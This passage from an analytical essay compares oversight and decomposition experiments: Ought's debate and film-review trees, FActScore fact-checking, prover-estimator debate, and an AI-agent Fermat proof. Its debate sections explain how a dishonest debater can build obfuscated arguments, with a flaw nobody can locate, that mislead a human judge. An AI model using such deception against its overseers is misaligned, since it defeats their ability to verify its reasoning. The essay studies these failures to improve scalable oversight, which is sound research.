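The newer model probably accounts for some of the speed, but the second team also started with a large advantage. Anthropic gave it the final theorem and 59 intermediate statements to prove, the definitions those statements used, a one-sentence outline of the proof and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. The agents didn't have to find the main divisions of the problem themselves, so the comparison can't show how well a stronger model would organise the same project from the beginning.

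The first team followed a published account of Andrew Wiles's proof from 1995, and Axiom's agents followed decades of journal articles. Mathematicians had already found the arguments and divided them into lemmas, although the agents had to divide them much further. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, thought that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a lot about what formalization can now do. A Mosaic group with a new reading question had no such account to follow and had to work out for itself how to split the problem.

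## Task structure, ability or search: the explanations compared

The main cases differ in several ways at once:

| Case | Do the pieces depend on each other? | Who did the work | Evidence each worker could reach | Aggregation rule | Did anyone try to deceive? | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic, 2018 | Yes, answers feed the questions above | Volunteers | One workspace and its links | A participant combines the answers | No | The right answer to a reading question |
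| Relay, 2018 | Yes, each turn builds on the last | Volunteer programmers | All earlier notes and code | The program's final output | No | The exact number |
| Album reviews, 2019 | Yes, replies settle the question above | Trained participants | At most 650 characters | A judge chooses after reading the replies | Yes, one of two experts | The honest answer wins consistently |
| Film reviews, 2019 | Partly, the last step assumes the others | At least four participants per step | Short quotes, or the subclaims | Weakest link | Yes, when the claim was false | The right verdict on each claim |
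| FActScore, people | Mostly not | Freelance fact-checkers | The biography and all of Wikipedia | Share of facts supported | No | Consistent verdicts on single facts |
| FActScore, automatic | Mostly not | Language models | Five passages per fact | Share of facts supported | No | An average close to the human one |
| Fermat proof, 2026 | Yes, through exact statements | Dozens of AI agents | Every statement and a shared plan | Every lemma must pass | No | Lean accepts the whole proof |

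People judged both the film reviews and FActScore's first biographies, but the two cases differed in almost every other way, so comparing them directly can't show which difference mattered. It is more useful to compare cases that share most of their features, such as one fact-checker applied to two kinds of text.

### How errors combine

Part of the difference lies in what happens to mistakes when someone combines the verdicts. Suppose a share *p* of the facts in some biographies is true, and the verifier accepts true facts at a rate *t* and false ones at a rate *f*. Then

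estimated score = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose 60% of the facts are true, and the verifier accepts 90% of the true facts and 15% of the false ones. It wrongly rejects 6% of all facts (0.6 × 0.1) and wrongly accepts another 6% (0.4 × 0.15). So 12% of its verdicts are wrong, but the estimated score is still exactly 60% because the errors cancel out.

They cancel exactly only by luck. The same verifier would give 82.5% to biographies in which 90% of the facts are true, and 37.5% to biographies in which 30% are. Rearranging the formula shows why such a verifier can still be useful:

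estimated score = *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*

The measured gap between two language models' scores is the true gap multiplied by *t* − *f*, which is 0.75 here. This shrinks the gap by a quarter, but the better model still scores higher, provided that *t* and *f* are the same for both models' texts. Lage and Ostermann found this pattern with real verifiers. All four ranked three systems correctly but understated the gap between the weakest and the strongest.

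Mistakes that are mostly in one direction don't cancel out. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged single facts better than Inst-LLaMA did, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, so its average scores were too high. Random mistakes matter less as the number of facts grows. With the made-up rates above and independent mistakes, the score for one biography of 35 facts would typically be off by about 6 points, and the average over 5,000 facts by about half a point.

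Under a weakest-link rule, mistakes add up instead. If judges accept each sound step 90% of the time, a sound argument with five steps passes 59% of the time, as calculated earlier. One with 42 steps, the number of subquestions in Ought's unfinished album-review tree, passes about 1% of the time. (The album game had no strict weakest-link rule, so this is only an illustration of scale.)

A long argument that passes is no more trustworthy than a short one that passes. Suppose judges accept each sound step 90% of the time, and a false argument has one bad step, which they accept 40% of the time. The false argument passes 26% of the time with five steps and about 0.5% of the time with 42. At either length, a sound argument is 2.25 times as likely to pass, but at 42 steps judges reject nearly all sound arguments too.

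Ought hoped to reduce such errors by giving each step to several people. If the majority decides each step and the judges' mistakes are independent, a sound argument passes this often:

| Judges per step | One step | 5 steps | 42 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 59% | 1% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 87% | 30% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 96% | 70% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 96% |

Having nine judges check each of 42 steps takes 378 judgments per argument, which is a lot of work for people but feasible. Shared mistakes are harder to deal with. If nearly everybody wrongly rejects one sound step in 20, a 42-step argument will pass at most about 12% of the time, however many judges there are. Voting can even make things worse, because a quote that misleads 60% of judges individually will mislead the majority of a panel of nine 73% of the time. This was often a problem with the film-review judges, whose average estimate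 was usually above 50% even for false claims.

Collecting many votes from a language model is easy, but the votes may share a bias. Min and colleagues tested a method in which the model being evaluated writes several more biographies of the same person. The verifier judges each fact once with each biography as context, and the majority verdict is used. Compared with asking Inst-LLaMA once from memory, this raised F1 from 61.2 to 66.0 on InstructGPT's texts but lowered it from 52.2 to 48.4 on ChatGPT's. The method also accepted the false claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, as the verifier with retrieval had.

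The film-review data don't support the weakest-link rule as an explanation for Ought's poor results. Judges did badly even on depth-1 arguments, which have only one step, so errors could not accumulate across steps. At the best settings, they accepted only 9 of 25 true claims.

The standard of success made more difference. At one of the settings Ought reported, the judges were right about 59% of the claims and accepted 20 of the 49, although 24 were true. That puts the share of true claims at 41%, 8 points below the actual 49%. ChatGPT with retrieval was off by 6.8 points when it estimated this share for biographies ChatGPT had written. Tossing a coin for each claim would give about 50% on average, closer than the judges' 41%, so an accurate estimate of the share is weak evidence that the individual verdicts are accurate.

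By Ought's standard, FActScore's human checkers would look unreliable too. Two of them agreed on 90% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies, which had about 35 facts each. If their disagreements were independent, they would agree on every fact in only about 3% of the biographies. The disagreements probably cluster in a few difficult biographies, so the true figure would be higher, but they would still agree on a whole biography much less often than on a single fact.

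### Whether a piece can stand alone

People agreed much more about single facts than about single steps of an argument. The rule for combining verdicts doesn't explain this difference, but the questions people had to answer may explain some of it. A FActScore worker decided whether Wikipedia supported a fact. A film-review judge saw a few quotes and gave the probability that a claim was true of a review they hadn't read. Two judges could read the quotes carefully, agree entirely on what they meant, and still give different probabilities because one trusted the expert more or guessed differently about the rest of the review.

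Atomic fact-checking also keeps an error in one verdict from affecting the others, because the checker looks up each fact separately. In Relay, one faulty line of code spoiled the work of everyone who came later. Something similar can happen when a model writes a biography. Min and colleagues found that facts near the end of a text were less accurate than those near the beginning, and suggest that early errors lead to later ones.

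Even in biographies, some facts can't be judged alone. When asked about John Estes, PerplexityAI described William Estes, an American actor. Someone who sees only "William Estes is an actor" can't know that it answers the wrong question. About a quarter of PerplexityAI's biographies contained irrelevant sentences like this, compared with roughly 1% for InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

The best evidence that task structure matters comes from applying one method, SAFE, to different texts. SAFE agreed with people on 72% of facts from biographies in Wei and colleagues' test and 84% in a later test by Zhao and colleagues. On claims from AI-written research reports, it was right only 55.9% of the time, no better than accepting every claim. SAFE could search the web in all three tests, and in the research-report test it ran on GPT-4.1, a far more capable model than FActScore's early verifiers. The method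 also did not depend on an expert who wanted the checker to fail. The studies determined the right answers in different ways, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but neither weak workers nor a lack of search can easily explain it.

Parts of a task can depend on each other without causing trouble if the connections between them are exact. Each part of the Fermat proof relied on other parts, but an agent could use a lemma without knowing its proof, because the formal statement contained everything the agent needed. In Ought's argument about the film banned in China, it was much less clear what the subclaims established together.

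### Arguments in which nobody can find the bad step

Atomic fact-checkers check every piece, but very large arguments have too many pieces for that. Schemes for judging them follow a single path through the argument and rely on an opponent to point to the flaw. One such scheme is debate, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers before a human judge. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem they found while testing debate with people as both debaters and judges. A dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong but neither can find the mistake in. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

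Their simplest example is the question of whether RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography, has any prime factors. A quick test shows that it does, without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above *X*.

At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Anyone who could reliably tell could also find the factors, which is far harder than showing that they exist. Splitting each range again only repeats the problem. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest side's proof that the quick test works must contain an error somewhere.

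Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to recognise this trick, because searching for factors looks quite different from proving that a test works. They were more worried about questions in physics, where they could build obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones. The debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It should also sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater uses the subclaim to support the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

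Honest arguments in these debates could also be long, and a mistake in any one step could ruin them. Two honest arguments had about 30 parts each when less than half of the tree had been written out. To favour the honest debater at the end of a branch, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable. Even if each step had a 99% chance of being right, 60 independent steps would all be right only 55% of the time.

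They concluded that an argument can be trusted only if checking random steps would probably expose a flaw. Suppose a judge checks ten random steps out of 1,000. If one step is bad, the judge has a 1% chance of finding it. If it takes 100 bad steps to make the argument fail, the judge has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. The argument therefore has to be either short or robust enough to survive many errors.

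Obfuscation doesn't explain the film-review results, because judges examined every step of those small trees. In the China example, they saw the bad step and accepted it. Obfuscation is more of a threat to the larger trees that Ought hoped to build, and to its shortcut of letting two experts agree on one branch. That shortcut works only if the honest expert knows where the other's answer fails.

Another problem Barnes and Christiano encountered is closer to the one with the film reviews. A dishonest debater would make several correct claims that together had a misleading implication. They responded by adding a question to each round about which answer the claims supported. Ought's trees already had a similar step, in which judges decided whether the subclaims were enough to establish the main claim. This question gives an opponent a chance to object, but the judge still has to answer it correctly.

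### Replacing the search for a flaw with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which nobody has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and argues either that the estimator's probability is too high or that it is too low. The process repeats with that subclaim until a person judges the last one.

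Each round compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims. The prover earns points by predicting the direction of any mismatch, and earns more for a larger mismatch. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an honest prover that exposes a lie can recover all the points it lost earlier.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true and still say that the whole argument fails, because one of the ten must be false. The prover has to pick a subclaim and will probably pick a true one, for which 90% is only 10 points too low. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding a mistake that it can't find either.

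The drawback is that an estimator could also cast doubt on an honest argument by lowering each probability slightly. Honest provers can be sure of winning only with arguments that are stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have a small effect on the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if, for every ε,

P(each subclaim wrong) ≤ ε implies P(conclusion wrong) ≤ ρε

This definition comes from a corrected version from July 2026, after three of the authors found and fixed an error in the original theorem. In their example, two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, and the claim is that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most an 8% chance of being wrong.

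A weakest-link argument with *q* steps has ρ equal to *q*, because a different step might fail each time. With 42 steps and a 2% chance of error in each, the conclusion could be wrong 84% of the time. ρ also affects how many debates training needs. If a dishonest argument has *q* subclaims per round and *d* rounds, an opponent who picks branches at random needs about *qᵈ* debates to find one flaw. Under the new rules, training needs roughly ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal. With ten subclaims and three rounds, that is 64 debates instead of 1,000 when ρ is 4, but still 1,000 when all ten subclaims must hold.

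An average over atomic facts is very stable in this sense. If each verdict has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, the expected score can't move by more than two percentage points. A formal proof is as unstable as an argument can be, since one bad lemma ruins it, but this does no harm when Lean checks the steps, because it makes practically no mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and probabilities for claims that rest on a lot of noisy evidence.

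It is unclear how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that a stable argument can always be built when there is enough independent evidence. But a judge would need some reason to think the evidence is independent, since several reports may come from one source. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether people can tell when evidence is independent.

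In the discussion below the summary, Barnes praised the mathematics but argued that it did not solve the examples in the original account of the problem. A judge can stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty was accepting honest arguments that look the same, and a long argument in which every step must hold still fails the test. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. Barnes also conceded that the debaters in the earlier experiments might have found more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

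The first attempt to train models under these rules failed too early to address obfuscation. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's reward was mostly negative or close to zero. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had the whole passage.

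Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the rules' incentives and what training teaches a model, and say the failure isn't merely a matter of scale. Their results don't establish this. Models that can't write relevant subclaims would fail under almost any rules, and they list the small models and shallow debates among their limitations. Ought had the same difficulty with Relay, where nobody could tell whether the players or the method was at fault.

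### How far search explains the difference

Search has clear support within fact-checking, where retrieval greatly reduced ChatGPT's errors on the same facts.

This doesn't extend to the older experiments as a whole. Mosaic's volunteers had the relevant passage, Ought's GPT-2 system could search Google, and Guan and Hou's estimator had the full text. In all three, the workers had access to the evidence but failed to use it well.

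The film reviews are a harder case. Judges could have noticed a gap in most of the false claims they accepted by comparing the claim with what the expert supplied, without any search. But someone has to search the whole review to find out whether it supports the missing part. Ought's judges could not do this, while FActScore's human checkers could search their whole source.

Search would also have changed who chose the evidence. Every quote in a film-review argument came from an expert arguing for or against the claim. A search tool can return useless passages, but it doesn't select them to mislead. VetScore's veterinary experts also worked from short excerpts, but nobody had chosen them to mislead, and the experts reached moderate agreement. This suggests that short quotes alone don't necessarily make judgments useless. However, these experts decided only whether the excerpts supported a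 claim, which is easier than guessing what the rest of a document contains.

Akhter and colleagues found that more evidence doesn't always help unless each subclaim is paired with the evidence relevant to it. They also found that wrong verdicts on subclaims did less damage when the verifier withheld judgment than when it confidently gave the wrong label. Ought's judges could withhold judgment only by giving a probability near 50%, which the weakest-link rule then turned into a pass or a fail depending on the threshold.

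Ought restricted what the judges could read because its experiments were meant to show how a weak judge could supervise experts who know more and have more time to think. A judge who could read the entire review would have had little need for the experts, and the experiment would have tested ordinary reading comprehension. Access to the text would probably have improved the judges' verdicts, but that would not have been a success for the method Ought was testing.

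### What more capable workers changed

Ability alone can't explain why fact-checking worked. FActScore's freelancers did a good job of it before any model took over, and reading an album review doesn't take rarer skills than checking a biography. The freelancers may have been better prepared than Ought's judges, but selection and training evidently don't make every claim easy to check, since PhD-level specialists did poorly on claims from research reports in their own fields.

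Ability mattered more in the experiments on producing answers. Ought acknowledged that some of Relay's volunteers could not have solved the puzzles even without splitting the work. GPT-2 was poor at writing subquestions, while an early version of Claude wrote them well enough to answer most of a different set of questions. By 2026, agents could divide the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into thousands of statements and prove them. These tasks and working conditions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the structure of a hard proof would not have enabled Relay's volunteers to do the same in ten-minute turns.

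To check facts, a model must be able to read a passage and tell whether it supports a short statement. Not every model can do this well enough, and Olmo accepted far too many facts even with retrieval. Beyond that level, extra ability makes it less necessary to split text into atomic facts. GPT-4 gained almost nothing from splitting in the MiniCheck test.

Replacing human workers with language models made larger experiments practical. Human checking cost $4 per biography, while Zhao and colleagues later measured the cost of automatic FActScore at 2 cents per answer. At the human price, few developers would have checked thousands of texts whenever they trained a new model. A language model could also work through the 195 assignments in Ought's unfinished album-review tree in minutes. Large trees and panels of nine judges are now practical, but the lower cost doesn't fix steps on which every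 copy of a model makes the same mistake.

### Differences that nobody has separated

Task structure is the best supported of the three explanations for the experiments on judging. People did well on simple facts, and both people and models did badly on complex claims even when they could search. For the experiments on producing answers, the workers' ability is a stronger explanation. Neither conclusion is secure, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

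Deception is the largest of these. The earlier example assumed that a verifier accepts 15% of false facts. That might be an average, with four-fifths of the false facts easy to spot and accepted 5% of the time, and the rest plausible and accepted 55% of the time. A language model that makes honest mistakes will produce both kinds, but an expert who wants to fool the judge will produce only plausible ones. The verifier's skill hasn't changed, but it now accepts 55% of the false facts, and a biography with 60% true facts scores 76%.

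Ought's malicious experts chose falsehoods to get past the judges, whereas nobody selected ChatGPT's errors to fool a verifier. FActScore's good results therefore don't show how well it would perform against a determined opponent. The film-review judges may have made some of their errors because the experts were skilled at misleading them, and it is unclear how many honest mistakes the same judges would have caught.

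FActScore's results rest on thousands of facts, while Ought's main figures rest on only 49 arguments. Ought also chose the settings for those figures afterwards. A few different verdicts would noticeably change the film-review accuracy. The correct answers were less certain too, since Ought later doubted some of the experts' labels.

A cleaner test would change one thing at a time. Judges could check biographical facts using only quotes supplied by two experts, one of them dishonest. If they still did well, the kind of claim would matter more than deception or limited reading. In a separate test, judges of the film-review arguments could read the full review, which would show how many of the errors came from restricted reading.

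The effect of ability should be the easiest to measure, because Ought published all of its film-review arguments along with the judges' estimates and explanations. Someone could give a current language model the same steps with the same quotes and compare its verdicts with the judges'. But Roger Ebert's reviews have been online for years and may well be in the model's training data. The model might then identify the film and draw on Ebert's opinion of it, which the judges were not supposed to know, so a fair test would need new reviews.
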